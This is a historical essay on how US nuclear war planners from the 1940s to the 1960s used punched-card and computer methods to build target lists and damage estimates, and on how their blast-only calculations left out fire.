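# How computers were used to plan nuclear war, and whether they enlarged the planners' errors

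## How a nuclear war plan is calculated

During the Cold War the United States kept standing plans for nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. In the late 1940s military planners began to list targets on punched cards, and over the following decades they used computers to choose aim points, predict damage and time the strikes so that one weapon would not destroy the next. In 1960 the armed services merged their separate plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first SIOP assigned several large weapons to many of its targets, and its damage estimates counted blast but not fire. Officials objected at the time to both the number of weapons and the omission of fire.

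Nuclear planning is a good case for studying whether computers enlarge planners' errors, because the planners had powerful machines, a mistake could have killed millions of people, and the files are partly open. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, has spent decades getting them declassified. No Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan, had been released when Burr (2007) published the official histories of the first two in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Censors still withheld some target numbers from 1962 after a further appeal in 2009.

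### From the President to the aim point

Two institutions dominated early planning. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), based near Omaha, Nebraska, was the Air Force command that held most US strategic nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services acting as one body, set the military requirements. On 16 August 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates added a third, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), to write the SIOP. U.S. Strategic Command, which later took over SAC's nuclear role, calls this a compromise because the new staff would write plans for every service's weapons but control none of them. Gates put the staff at SAC headquarters to use SAC's computers and planning experience. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also became director of the JSTPS, with a Navy vice admiral as his deputy.

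Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) lists only 186 permanent posts on the staff after the first plan was complete, 129 of them Air Force. The joint staff therefore took over the Air Force's methods as well as its building.

Guidance reaches this staff in stages. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes four. The President issues a directive, usually broad, on national objectives and the range of attacks that should be available. The Secretary of Defense turns it into a policy document of fewer than twenty pages with planning assumptions, attack options and types of target. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs expands that into an annex of about 250 pages, which sets, among other things, how much damage the planners must achieve. The JSTPS then uses the annex to work out which weapon goes where, and when.

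GAO based this account on manuals, briefings and interviews, without access to the policy documents, and warned that it could not fully verify that the process worked as officials described. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) gives some reason for doubt. Burr found that the Omaha staff worked with little civilian scrutiny until the mid-1980s and developed plans without reference to guidance from Presidents Carter and Reagan. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and fewer still understood the method that turns presidential guidance into a plan.

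The JSTPS first chooses targets, then assigns weapons to them, then sets the timing. SAC's history describes this process for SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962. The staff started from an inventory of some 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, picked out the strategically significant ones, and listed them in a file on computer tape. It gave each installation a value. A computer then grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and looked for the smallest number of aim points that would meet the damage requirements.

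Planners call an aim point a desired ground zero, or DGZ. One DGZ can serve for several targets. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, grouped 3,729 installations under 1,060 aim points.

To assign a weapon, a planner took an aim point from a priority list, chose a sortie (one flight by one bomber or missile), studied the defences and sketched a route. The planner then calculated the weapon's chance of arriving from the factors that might stop it. If the chance was too low, the planner altered the flight or tried a different one. The staff recorded every sortie on machine-processed cards and sent them to the commands that owned the aircraft and missiles. The commands wrote detailed flight plans and returned the cards, and a computer searched them for sorties that would arrive over neighbouring targets at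 dangerous moments. The result was a timing sheet for each sortie. The process took about eight months for SIOP-63; by 1991, according to GAO, it took about eighteen.

### What a nuclear explosion does

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. About 85 percent of the energy produces blast and heat, and 15 percent is nuclear radiation, according to Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*.

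Blast is a wall of compressed air that the expanding fireball drives outward. Engineers measure its overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch. Overpressure crushes buildings, and the accompanying wind throws people and objects about. The Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* (2020) gives the radius of severe damage, within which almost all buildings collapse, as about a quarter of a mile for a one-kiloton burst and half a mile for a ten-kiloton burst, somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. For one megaton the radius is slightly more than two miles. A thousand times the yield therefore multiplies the radius by only eight or nine.

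Thermal radiation, the flash of light and heat, burns skin and ignites wood, vegetation and other fuel at long distances. Rain, fog or an intervening building weakens it, so its effect depends more on weather and surroundings than that of blast does. Even so, the Department of Defense expects heat to cause more casualties than any other effect when a weapon bursts at a suitable height over a populated area in clear weather. In clear air, the reach of heat also increases faster with yield than the reach of blast, because blast energy fills a volume of air while light spreads over the surface of a sphere. A calculation that counts only blast therefore leaves out more damage for a megaton weapon than for a kiloton one.

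A nuclear weapon releases some of its radiation in the first minute and some later, as fallout. If the fireball touches the ground, it lifts earth and debris, which come back down as radioactive particles, often far downwind. According to Atomic Archive's *Basic Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a burst higher than the fireball's radius produces negligible immediate fallout. SAC's history records that the planners of the first SIOP kept within their radiation limits by setting many weapons to burst in the air instead of on the ground.

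### The probability of damage

Planners can't know whether a given bomber will get through or a given missile will work, so war plans use probabilities. Assurance of delivery is the calculated probability that at least one weapon reaches the point of release for a target. It doesn't include the chance that the weapon then destroys the target. President Eisenhower approved a minimum of 75 percent in February 1960, and the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the planners had scheduled weapons against each target until they reached the assurance they wanted.

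A damage criterion is the kind and degree of damage that the plan requires. For SIOP-63 the Joint Chiefs asked for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and certain other nuclear installations. The percentage refers to damage expectancy, the calculated probability that a target suffers the required damage, counting both arrival and effect. GAO gives it as a product:

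DE = PA × PD

PA, the probability of arrival, combines the chances that the weapon survives on the ground before launch, works, and gets past the defences. PD, the probability of damage, depends on yield, accuracy, height of burst, the size and hardness of the target, and its distance from the aim point. The planners described hardness with vulnerability numbers, a code for how much blast each type of structure can withstand.

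As GAO explains it, a damage expectancy of 60 percent is a 60 percent probability of damaging any eligible target to the specified level, not a prediction that every target will be 60 percent destroyed. In the other 40 percent of cases, the damage may range from just short of that level to none. If the specified level refers to blast, a factory that the shock wave leaves standing but that then burns down falls into the 40 percent.

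Many of the numbers that go into PA are also matters of judgment. In 1961 a JSTPS committee proposed assuming that 2.7 percent of missile warheads would be duds, while SAC's representative held out for 5 percent. Power settled on 2.7. But in a dispute over how much darkness and bad weather would hinder bombing, he chose the more pessimistic view because he thought it better to underestimate American capability than to overestimate it. Three decades later, GAO found that planners still tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. Because the factors are multiplied together, modest caution in each can lower PA substantially. Five factors of 0.98 give 0.90, but lowering each to 0.95 gives 0.77.

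When one weapon falls short of the requirement, the planner can add others at the same aim point. Suppose each has a probability p of doing the required damage, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the rest. One weapon fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

DE for n weapons = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a weapon has a 0.8 chance of arriving and a 0.75 chance of doing the required damage if it arrives, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. (These figures are invented but plausible.) The chance that at least one weapon succeeds is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 with two weapons and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 with three, so a 90 percent requirement takes three weapons.

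Independence is a strong assumption. If the three weapons share a route and the defences there stop either all of them or none, the 0.8 applies once to the whole group, and the damage expectancy is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 0.79. A third weapon of the same kind then adds very little. The planners knew this, and for a single target they chose delivery vehicles from different types of base and different regions. The formula also ignores the combined effects of explosions, such as when one weakens a building and a second brings it down. This omission makes it underestimate damage. In 1961 the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha asked the JSTPS to take fuller account of the overlapping effects of weapons on adjacent aim points.

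### The same rule for a thousand targets

For a single target, the difference between two weapons and three may look like ordinary prudence. Applied to a thousand targets of the same kind, with one aim point each, the rule produces these totals:

| Weapons per target | Damage expectancy | Weapons in the plan | Targets damaged as required, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1,000 | 600 |
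| 2 | 0.840 | 2,000 | 840 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 3,000 | 936 |

The third thousand weapons destroy only 96 more targets, so each additional target takes more than ten weapons. The plan also allows for the loss of many weapons, but most would arrive. If each weapon has a 0.8 chance of arriving, about 512 of the targets would receive all three weapons, 384 would receive two, 96 would receive one and 8 would receive none. Nearly nine targets in ten would suffer at least two nuclear explosions. This explains Burr's remark that a 90 percent requirement meant several weapons for each aim point, and that overkill, destruction beyond what the stated purpose requires, was intrinsic to the SIOP.

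It does not follow that a computer was to blame. That charge can mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The staff's own rules provide a standard for judging whether the program did what its users asked. *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (Blouin and Ingelido, 1960) circulated the ground rules that the JSTPS adopted in September 1960, which told planners to schedule only the weapons needed for the desired destruction and to use "realistic probability factors". Assurance of delivery in the first SIOP averaged 85 percent, above the required minimum of 75. This gap does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because weapons come in whole numbers and rounding up can produce such an excess. If each weapon has a 0.6 chance of arriving, one weapon falls short of the 75 percent minimum, while two give an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives. For SIOP-63 the Joint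 Chiefs also allowed higher damage wherever forces permitted, so a program that kept adding weapons would have been following their instructions.

Suppose that the true probability of damage, including fire, is 0.95, but the staff enters 0.75 because it counts only blast. With the correct figure, p is 0.76 and two weapons reach 0.94, so the omission adds one unnecessary weapon per target, a thousand in all. Other errors don't change the count. If the damage figure is 0.75 and the true chance of arrival is 0.9, but a cautious planner enters 0.8, the plan still assigns three weapons per target, because even with the true figure two weapons reach only 0.894, about half a percentage point short of the required 0.9. In both cases a clerk with a slide rule would have arrived at the same number of weapons. To show that the computer enlarged the error, one would need evidence that it let the staff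 apply the rule to more targets than people could have handled by hand, or that its printed results made the plan harder to dispute.

The effect of leaving out fire does not show in the results of the calculation, but planners could have used the same calculation to measure it. Raising the probability that an arriving weapon destroys its target from 0.75 to 0.95 and running the program again would have cut the requirement from 3,000 weapons to 2,000. But someone first had to supply a number for fire, and an organization that does not regard fire as part of its problem has no reason to ask for one. The scholar Lynn Eden calls such a settled way of defining problems an organizational frame. Including fire would not have removed all of the repetition, however. With a 0.8 chance of arrival, a single weapon can never give a damage expectancy above 0.8, however destructive it is, so a 90 percent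 requirement would still have put two weapons on every target.

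## Target lists on punched cards, 1945–1959

Damage requirements largely determine how many weapons a planner puts on each target, but the total depends just as much on the length of the target list. An American plan of 1948 aimed at 70 Soviet cities, and in 1956 SAC wanted weapons for 3,400 aim points. The officials who set up the first target file after the Second World War had instead meant to gather facts about everything an air force might bomb, and then use those facts to find the few places worth bombing.

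### The search for vital industries

The planners' method came from the air war against Germany. American air officers in London wanted to bomb selected factories, but their service had no staff who could work out which ones. Rostow (1963) recalled in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* that they turned to civilians for help. Economists joined units such as the Enemy Objectives Unit, which studied Germany, and the Joint Target Group, which studied Japan.

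*The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World*, an article by Collier and Lakoff in the magazine Limn, describes how these economists worked. They started from the end products that mattered to the enemy's forces and traced the materials and parts that went into them. For each industry involved, they estimated the "cushion", or the reserves the enemy could draw on, and the "depth", or the time before a loss would reach the military supply lines. They also considered "substitutability", or whether another product could do the same job. An industry with small reserves, a short delay and no substitute made a good target, and destroying a handful of its plants might be enough.

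The method suited a small bomber force, which had to concentrate on one or two industries. Its record was mixed. According to Schmidt's *Targeting Organizations* (1993), analysts and commanders quarrelled in 1944 over whether to attack oil or railways, until intercepted messages revealed fuel shortages throughout the German forces. The Joint Target Group decided that Japan had no industrial bottlenecks to attack and turned to incendiary raids on whole urban areas. Haywood Hansell, who had commanded bombers in the Pacific, thought the group had simply taken up a tactic that was easier to carry out and measure.

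After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey warned that a shortage of target intelligence at the start of another conflict might be disastrous. At the end of 1945 the Army's air staff created the Strategic Vulnerability Branch to prevent such a shortage. Its director of research, James Lowe, had served in the Joint Target Group. The branch was to analyse the vulnerability of every country, including the United States, so that bombers could attack the right targets as soon as a war began. Its staff planned to build a worldwide database called the Bombing Encyclopedia, analyse it by region and industry, and then prepare maps and other materials for the targets they selected.

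### Cards, codes and runs

Lowe explained the system in lectures at the Air War College in 1946 and 1948. The staff plotted each potential objective on a map and gave it a number. They then coded facts about it, including the type of installation, the number of employees, the raw materials it used, and what it made and in what quantity, and punched them into an IBM card. Each item always went in the same columns, so a machine could go through thousands of cards and pick out or add up whatever the operator specified.

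To find the fighter plants around Moscow, for example, an analyst would ask for the cards coded for both that kind of plant and that area. Lowe called this a "run". Another run on the same cards could list every plant in the area, whatever it made. Folders in a filing cabinet can be kept in only one order, so those filed by industry are hard to find by region.

Lowe promised that machine methods would let the branch work with a small fraction of the usual staff, almost eliminate human error, and give analysts nearly any combination of industrial information they needed "without error".

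Punched-card machines could, at most, prevent errors in retrieval. If a clerk punched the wrong output for a factory, the machine would return the wrong figure every time. Many mistakes about targets arise well before a card is punched. In the summer of 1950 a planning group at General MacArthur's headquarters chose 220 targets in Korea, and about a fifth of them did not exist. Schmidt attributes this partly to faulty maps and partly to poor map reading. A card punched from a faulty map would have carried the same mistake.

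The other promises did not fare much better. According to the geographer Derek Gregory on the blog Geographical Imaginations, the press reported in April 1949 that the work had doubled since the previous summer and that the Air Force wanted money for more intelligence officers and civilian analysts. Ordinary lists also stayed in use. Clinard (1959), in *Developments in Air Targeting*, a series of classified articles for intelligence officers, wrote that in the early days analysts had kept most of their evaluated intelligence in lists by country and category, and that a complete, current set was seldom available. Analysts still could not get every combination they wanted on request, even after a new file had replaced the cards. Johnson, in the closing part of the series, counted more than 200 requests from analysts for machine runs on that file. Existing programs could handle about 65, and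 128 were still waiting for a programmer to start on them.

The Encyclopedia nevertheless grew quickly. Work on the Soviet Union began in January 1946, and within six months the staff had punched cards for 5,594 targets, by Gregory's account. Clinard put the 1946 total at about 2,000, perhaps because his count came from an earlier month. By 1959 there were more than 78,000 entries, about 14 times Gregory's figure and 39 times Clinard's. An entry meant that analysts had identified a place as a possible target, not that anyone had decided to attack it.

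### What the form recorded

Early in 1957 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the Target Data Inventory, a shorter compilation, the basis for the nuclear sections of all commands' war plans. Its codes and reference numbers had to match those in every other target publication, so the Air Force's Directorate of Targets designed a standard form and had its analysts fill one in for each entry in the Encyclopedia. The directorate kept a set of the results on magnetic tape.

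Clinard described the form's five parts, which held processing codes, the target's identity and location, its category and characteristics, the maps and photographs that covered it, and the sources. Analysts entered the target's elevation in tens of feet, its roof cover in thousands of square feet and its output in thousands of pounds. A "2" in one box meant that the US European Command had nominated the target. Letters in another box marked information that collectors still needed, such as the size of the labour force. Analysts used estimates of national output from a supplementary form to work out each plant's share of its industry.

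Clinard mentions no fields for cushion, depth or substitutability, or for how readily a building would burn. The first three are properties of an economy, and a form for a single installation could hardly have held them. Analysts could recover some of this information, but only by requesting printed lists of the plants that supplied a given industry with components. A plant's share of national output is a poor measure of its importance. A factory that makes a tenth of a country's steel is unimportant if the country has a year's steel in stock, and a small workshop may be vital if it is the only source of some part.

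Henry Nash, who worked as an analyst on the Encyclopedia and later taught political science, recalled that each nomination needed a statement of about fifty words or fewer on the target and its strategic importance. A run of the cards could sort targets by output, location or priority, but it could not check whether the stated reason still held. Clinard warned analysts who filled in the forms against a "mechanical approach" to the information, because they might lose the feel for it on which their judgments depended.

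### A mesh that widened

Lowe had expected the Encyclopedia to work as a "fine mesh". A country might offer 70,000 potential objectives, and analysts would sift them down to "the 70 odd or 7" that the air force could attack and whose loss would contribute most to its mission. The selection depended on the size of the American force as well as the enemy's economy, so a larger force would add targets to the list even if the analysis of the economy stayed the same.

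The 1948 plan used 133 atomic bombs against 70 Soviet cities, and planners expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill 2.7 million people (historian David Alan Rosenberg's paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck*, 1994). The American stockpile passed 2,000 weapons by 1955 and 12,000 by 1959.

In 1949 the Joint Chiefs added targets whose destruction would slow a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, they gave first priority to destroying the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. Rosenberg regards this new priority as a powerful cause of the growth in targets. Bombers, unlike steelworks, can move, so planners who wanted to stop them all had to consider every airfield with a long enough runway. By 1955 they had identified some 960 airfields as potential targets, which greatly increased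 their estimates of the weapons they needed.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon study group, assessed the plans for mid-1955 and presented its findings to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*. The plans included attacks on 645 airfields in the Soviet bloc, but some 320 emergency airfields would escape attack. Fallout might temporarily close a quarter of these, leaving at least 240 where Soviet bombers could disperse. The group calculated that even if only 5 percent of the Soviet aircraft survived, they could carry 75 atomic weapons to the United States. It recommended more weapons to cover the remaining fields.

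The argument has some force, because a few surviving bombers could have done terrible damage. But it sets no obvious limit on the number of weapons, since better intelligence would find more runways and each would be a reason to ask for another weapon. The briefing also contained a strong objection to its own recommendation. If the Soviet Union struck first, the group said, the American attack might not materially reduce Soviet atomic capability. Many of the additional weapons would then have hit empty runways.

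### The requirements study of 1956

In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs told Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the other commands to state how many nuclear weapons they would need in 1959. SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) fills more than 800 pages. The National Security Archive, which published the study in 2015, describes it as the most detailed American target list yet declassified, although it was a statement of requirements rather than a war plan.

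SAC's planners intended to attack in two stages, first destroying Soviet-bloc air power and then, "systematically", the resources that supported the war. They counted government control centres, fuel stores, aircraft factories and nuclear plants as part of air power. The industries that wartime economists had searched for bottlenecks now belonged mainly to the second stage. The lists named more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities.

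In 1956 SAC wanted weapons for 3,400 aim points but could name only 2,345 of them. It added the other 1,055, nearly a third of the total, "on basis of projected intelligence". Some were places that SAC knew of but had not precisely located, and others were estimates of what intelligence officers would find by 1959. Rosenberg describes a loop in which new intelligence produced new targets, which in turn produced requirements for weapons, but for these targets SAC stated the requirement before the intelligence had arrived.

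The influence of such studies on weapons production is less clear. At the same time, the Joint Chiefs were preparing guidance for the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons. When the commands asked for an extension, the Air Force chief of staff argued that this guidance did not require the studies, and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

Counts of installations are easy to confuse with counts of aim points. SAC listed 179 installations in Moscow, including a penicillin factory, and the National Security Archive's commentary at one point calls them all ground zeros. But the Moscow entry in the longer list begins with seven sets of coordinates, which are probably the aim points. The main counts from the period are as follows.

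| Date | List | Entries | What an entry stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1946 | Bombing Encyclopedia, Soviet Union only | 5,594 | A potential target |
| 1956 | SAC study, unrestricted | 3,400 | An aim point, known or projected |
| 1956 | SAC study, restricted | 1,209 | An aim point |
| 1959 | Bombing Encyclopedia, worldwide | More than 78,000 | An identified potential target |
| 1959 | Target Data Inventory | More than 14,000 | A target for use in war plans: over 9,000 installations and 4,500 populated places |

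### Who lengthened the lists

Cheap storage made it possible to keep 78,000 entries, but a file that large could still have served a plan for only 70 targets, as Lowe had in mind. People at several levels decided to attack thousands of places.

Presidents Truman and Eisenhower left most nuclear planning to the military. NSC 30, a National Security Council paper of 1948, reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the President but set no limits on planning. The Joint Chiefs chose and ranked the categories of targets, and each commander with nuclear weapons drew up a separate list within those categories. In 1955 the Army proposed a joint group to select targets for all the commands, but the Joint Staff recommended against it. Schmidt reports that at one time two commanders had each targeted the same 115 airfields and 40 industrial complexes in the Far East, and three had targeted the same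 37 airfields and 7 complexes. SAC's planners noted in 1956 that they had assigned weapons to some low-priority targets only because other commands wanted them hit.

SAC's stated rule was to include every target that fitted one of the category codes listed in the study and served either of the two tasks. The cards probably lengthened the list most through this rule, which could work only if every installation had already been coded. The Directorate of Targets had been doing that coding for ten years. A wartime economist looking at a steelworks would have asked whether steel mattered, but under SAC's rule the plant's code was very nearly enough to put it on the list. SAC's planners applied code 275, "population", to every city on their lists without explaining why.

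Even so, the machines did not set the length of the list. Using the same files, the same SAC planners drew up a second version for a fixed supply of nuclear material. It had 1,209 aim points, about a third as many as the longer one. In 1957 Army and Navy planners argued that SAC was assigning more weapons than it needed to the installations on its list. Later that year planners began work on an "alternative undertaking", a list of the highest-priority targets for use if a Soviet attack reduced the force to a quarter of its strength. The Army and Navy had an interest in the outcome, since a smaller nuclear offensive would have left more money for conventional forces. But their proposals show that officers at the time could imagine a much shorter list and argue for it.

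Clinard thought the target lists had grown before planners turned to machines. More destructive weapons, he wrote, had made it necessary to target places that planners had previously left out, and the longer lists then overwhelmed the old methods. Johnson made a similar point about the computer models of the late 1950s, arguing that the problem itself required so much data, "models or no models". Both men wrote from inside the targeting effort and had reason to present its machines as a response to need. But the dates support them on the main decision, because the Joint Chiefs gave priority to Soviet atomic forces in 1950, when the Encyclopedia was still a card file. Clinard also judged that answering most of the planners' questions by hand would have taken too much time and money, so a staff without machines might well have had to settle for fewer targets.

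## How blast became the only damage planners calculated, 1945–1959

A target list shows planners where to aim, but they must also predict damage to work out how many weapons each target needs. American officers had learned a great deal about damage to cities during the Second World War. Fire caused 80 percent of that damage, according to the National Security Resources Board's *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks* (1950), a study for civil defence firefighters. Yet by the early 1950s Air Force analysts had a reliable method of predicting nuclear damage that left out fire.

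### From precision bombing to Hiroshima

Planners' focus on blast predates the atomic bomb. In the 1930s American air strategists hoped to win wars by destroying particular factories, power plants and transport links. The magazine *Invention & Technology* describes their interest in New York, where a loss of electricity would have stopped the transit system, the water pumps and 270,000 factory motors. Planning such attacks meant predicting whether a given bomb would wreck a given building, and high-explosive bombs wreck buildings mainly by blast. According to CISAC's summary of her book *Whole World on Fire*, Lynn Eden argues that the doctrine of precision bombing led the Air Force to predict nuclear blast very well but to learn little about fire.

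American airmen had experience using fire as a weapon. In 79 major missions against 64 Japanese cities, the Twentieth Air Force dropped 93,000 tons of incendiary bombs and only 650 tons of other bombs. The attacks burned about 175 square miles.

In October 1945 a small team from the US Strategic Bombing Survey went to Hiroshima to study physical damage. Its instructions gave first priority to buildings, bridges and utilities, and second priority to machine tools and chimneys. Fire came under "other factors", along with the city's earlier air raids and the exact point of the explosion. The team nevertheless called fire "unquestionably the most important" of these factors, and the Survey's *The Effects of The Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima, Japan* (1947) covers it at length. The surveyors found about 60,000 of 90,000 buildings destroyed or severely damaged over 9.5 square miles, and everything combustible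 burned over 4.4 square miles. They classed buildings both by resistance to high explosive and by how readily the structure or its contents would burn.

The physicist Harold Brode, who worked on blast for decades before turning to fire, later reread the reports on both atomic bombings. According to his *Book Review on Fire* (Brode 2005), the surveyors were instructed to measure blast damage, and in several places they expressed annoyance that fire had made this harder. A building that has collapsed and then burned is poor evidence of the pressure that brought it down. Still, the surveyors documented the fire damage in detail, which gave anyone who later wanted to predict fire a starting point.

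*City on Fire*, Eden's 2004 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates the first schemes for predicting atomic damage to 1947 and 1948. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to sudden loads were important to this early work, but no comparable fire experts took part. Brode accepts this account but doubts that anyone left them out on purpose, since he thinks he was too close to the process to have missed a conspiracy. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral witness, because Eden's book relies heavily on his research. His explanation is still an ordinary one, that an office that hires structural engineers will get good answers about structures.

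### What the vulnerability number encodes

By the early 1950s, physical vulnerability analysts in Air Force intelligence had developed the vulnerability number, which predicted blast damage quite accurately, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004). The fullest public explanations of it come from the 1970s, and some details may have been different in the 1950s.

*Hand Calculator Programs for Weapons Effects Analyses* (Culler 1976), written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, uses the target code 25P6 as an example. The P means that the target fails mainly under overpressure. A Q would mean that the wind behind the blast wave does most of the damage. The 25 is a pressure on a scale where each step multiplies the pressure by 1.2. The 6, called the K factor, adjusts for yield, because a larger weapon pushes on a building for longer and can destroy it at a lower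 pressure. Destroying half of all 25P6 targets takes 74 pounds per square inch from a 100-kiloton weapon but only 55 from a one-megaton weapon.

The system deals in halves because buildings of the same type do not all fail at the same pressure. It assumes that their breaking points follow a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. For P targets the share that suffers the specified damage is

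share damaged = Φ( ln(p / p₅₀) / 0.30 )

Here p is the pressure at the building, p₅₀ is the pressure that damages half the buildings of that type, and Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution, which turns its input into a share between 0 and 1. In an invented example, p₅₀ for one type of factory is 10 pounds per square inch. The formula then predicts the specified damage to about 1 percent of such factories at 5 pounds, 73 percent at 12 pounds and 99 percent at 20 pounds.

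The planner next needs the weapon radius, which is roughly the distance at which the pressure has fallen to p₅₀. Suppose that it is 6,000 feet. Bombs also miss, and planners express the aiming error as the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the aim point that half the bombs will fall inside. If everything within the weapon radius R counts as destroyed and everything beyond it as intact, the probability of damage is

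PD = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

With an aiming error (CEP) of 6,000 feet, the probability of damage (PD) is 0.5. Halving the CEP to 3,000 feet raises the PD to 0.94. The full method, which allows for variation in targets' breaking points, gives slightly lower figures of about 0.48 and 0.90.

If fire would gut the same factory anywhere within 12,000 feet, the simple formula gives a true PD of 0.94 even with the poorer aim. One weapon that arrives would then meet a 90 percent requirement, but a planner using the blast figure of 0.5 would call for four. The planner could not find this mistake from the vulnerability number, because all three of its parts describe how a target responds to pressure.

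The system nonetheless did its intended job very well. An analyst could describe any new kind of target with a short code, apply the same equations to a steelworks or a radar station, and get the same answer as a colleague using the same handbook. Culler attributes its wide acceptance to this combination of simplicity and generality. The system used the same spread in breaking points for every kind of P target, which greatly reduced the amount of test data analysts needed. For some targets, such as concrete bunkers, which do not burn, blast was also the right effect to calculate.

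None of this required an electronic computer. Analysts worked from graphs, tables and hand calculations, and Culler complained that the opportunities for error were everywhere. His programs for a pocket calculator made the work ten or even a hundred times faster, and he fairly described the results as "equally accurate". He told users to treat the programs "as tools, not as oracles".

In the 1970s RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, issued a calculator for estimating damage to targets. Kephart (1977), in *Damage Probability Computer for Point Targets with P and Q Vulnerability Numbers*, warned users that its results could be "grossly in error" because of uncertainty about yield, accuracy, height of burst, and the target's location and strength. Kephart also noted that the calculator did not count cratering, ground shock or fallout. Neither list includes fire, though Kephart was careful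 to describe the tool's limits.

### A house that could not burn

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission's test site in Nevada let the analysts check their predictions against real explosions. In a test called Annie, on 17 March 1953, a 16.4-kiloton device exploded 300 feet above the desert. Cameras filmed the blast destroying House No. 1, and the pictures became some of the best-known images of the atomic age. Burr, drawing on Eden's research, reports that the testers had made the house highly fire-resistant beforehand so that they could measure the blast better.

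Keeping the Nevada test houses from burning was sensible in an experiment on blast. Heat from the fireball arrives before the blast wave, so an ordinary house might already have been alight when the pressure hit it. If it had then burned down, the engineers could not have told from the ashes which beams the blast had broken. The surveyors in Hiroshima had faced the same problem.

But the test could not show how fire would have damaged an ordinary house, because the treated house would have stayed unburned whether an ordinary one in its place would have scorched, smouldered or burned down. To find out, the testers would have needed to expose untreated, furnished houses at several distances, in both damp and dry weather. Even those tests would have shown only how single buildings catch fire, whereas the great wartime fires grew from thousands of separate fires that merged.

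The people running the tests paid some attention to heat. During the same explosion, they exposed eight outdoor and four indoor home shelters to radiation, heat and blast, and *Effects of an Atomic Explosion on Underground and Basement Types of Home Shelters* reports the results. The Federal Civil Defense Administration had proposed the shelters and wanted to know whether people inside would survive. The target analysts wanted to know when buildings fail, and they treated fire as interference.

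Each series of test explosions improved the data on blast and added much less on fire, which also affected later arguments about what could be predicted. By the end of the 1950s an analyst could truthfully say that blast predictions rested on far better evidence than fire predictions, but the difference was partly a result of how the testers had chosen to run their experiments.

### What other officials knew about fire

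Other parts of the government paid close attention to fire, especially those preparing for an attack on the United States. A civil defence office under the Secretary of Defense prepared a study, which the National Security Resources Board published through the Office of the President. The study describes how a firestorm formed in Hamburg in 1943. Within twenty minutes of the first bombs, two-thirds of the buildings in a 4.5-square-mile area were on fire. The separate fires merged into a column of burning gas more than 2.5 miles high, which drew in air so strongly that the wind a mile and a half away rose from 11 to 33 miles an hour.

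The study also listed the factors that make a city burn: the density and combustibility of its buildings, the gaps between them, the size of the area, and humidity, rain and wind. It suggested a way to assess these factors for American cities and gave probabilities for ordinary fires. A ten-foot gap between two brick buildings had about a 50 percent chance of stopping a fire, and a fire wall rising above the roofline about 90 percent. These barriers failed in a firestorm, so the estimates could not be applied directly to a nuclear attack, but they show that some numbers for fire were available to people who needed them.

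Nuclear weapons made firefighting a less important unknown in estimating fire damage. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's manual *Radiological Defense* (1951) judged that little or nothing could have contained the fire in Hiroshima. The explosion destroyed nearly 70 percent of the city's firefighting equipment and killed or injured about 80 percent of the firemen on duty.

The clearest warning about fire came from RAND, which worked for the Air Force. In 1952 it studied the hydrogen bombs that American scientists expected to build soon, and concluded that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. The prediction applied only to densely built-up areas. The strategist Bernard Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset presented the results throughout the government, including to President Truman. RAND gave two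 reasons why a hydrogen bomb was more likely than an atomic bomb to cause a firestorm. It produces more heat at any given level of blast damage, and because it does its damage at longer distances, the heat has more time to start fires before the blast wave arrives. The blast wind may blow the flames out, but the gentler wind that follows in the opposite direction can revive and fan them.

RAND divided the ground around the explosion into four zones of damage, and the firestorm reached into the outermost, Zone IV. There the blast would destroy houses, but concrete buildings and underground shelters might survive it. The analysts warned that people in such shelters could suffocate or roast. But they wrote that the explosion would destroy "hard" plants, including some steelworks and power stations, only within Zone II, much closer in. The probability table did not include the chance that fire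 would ruin steelworks in Zone IV, though it might not have ruined them all.

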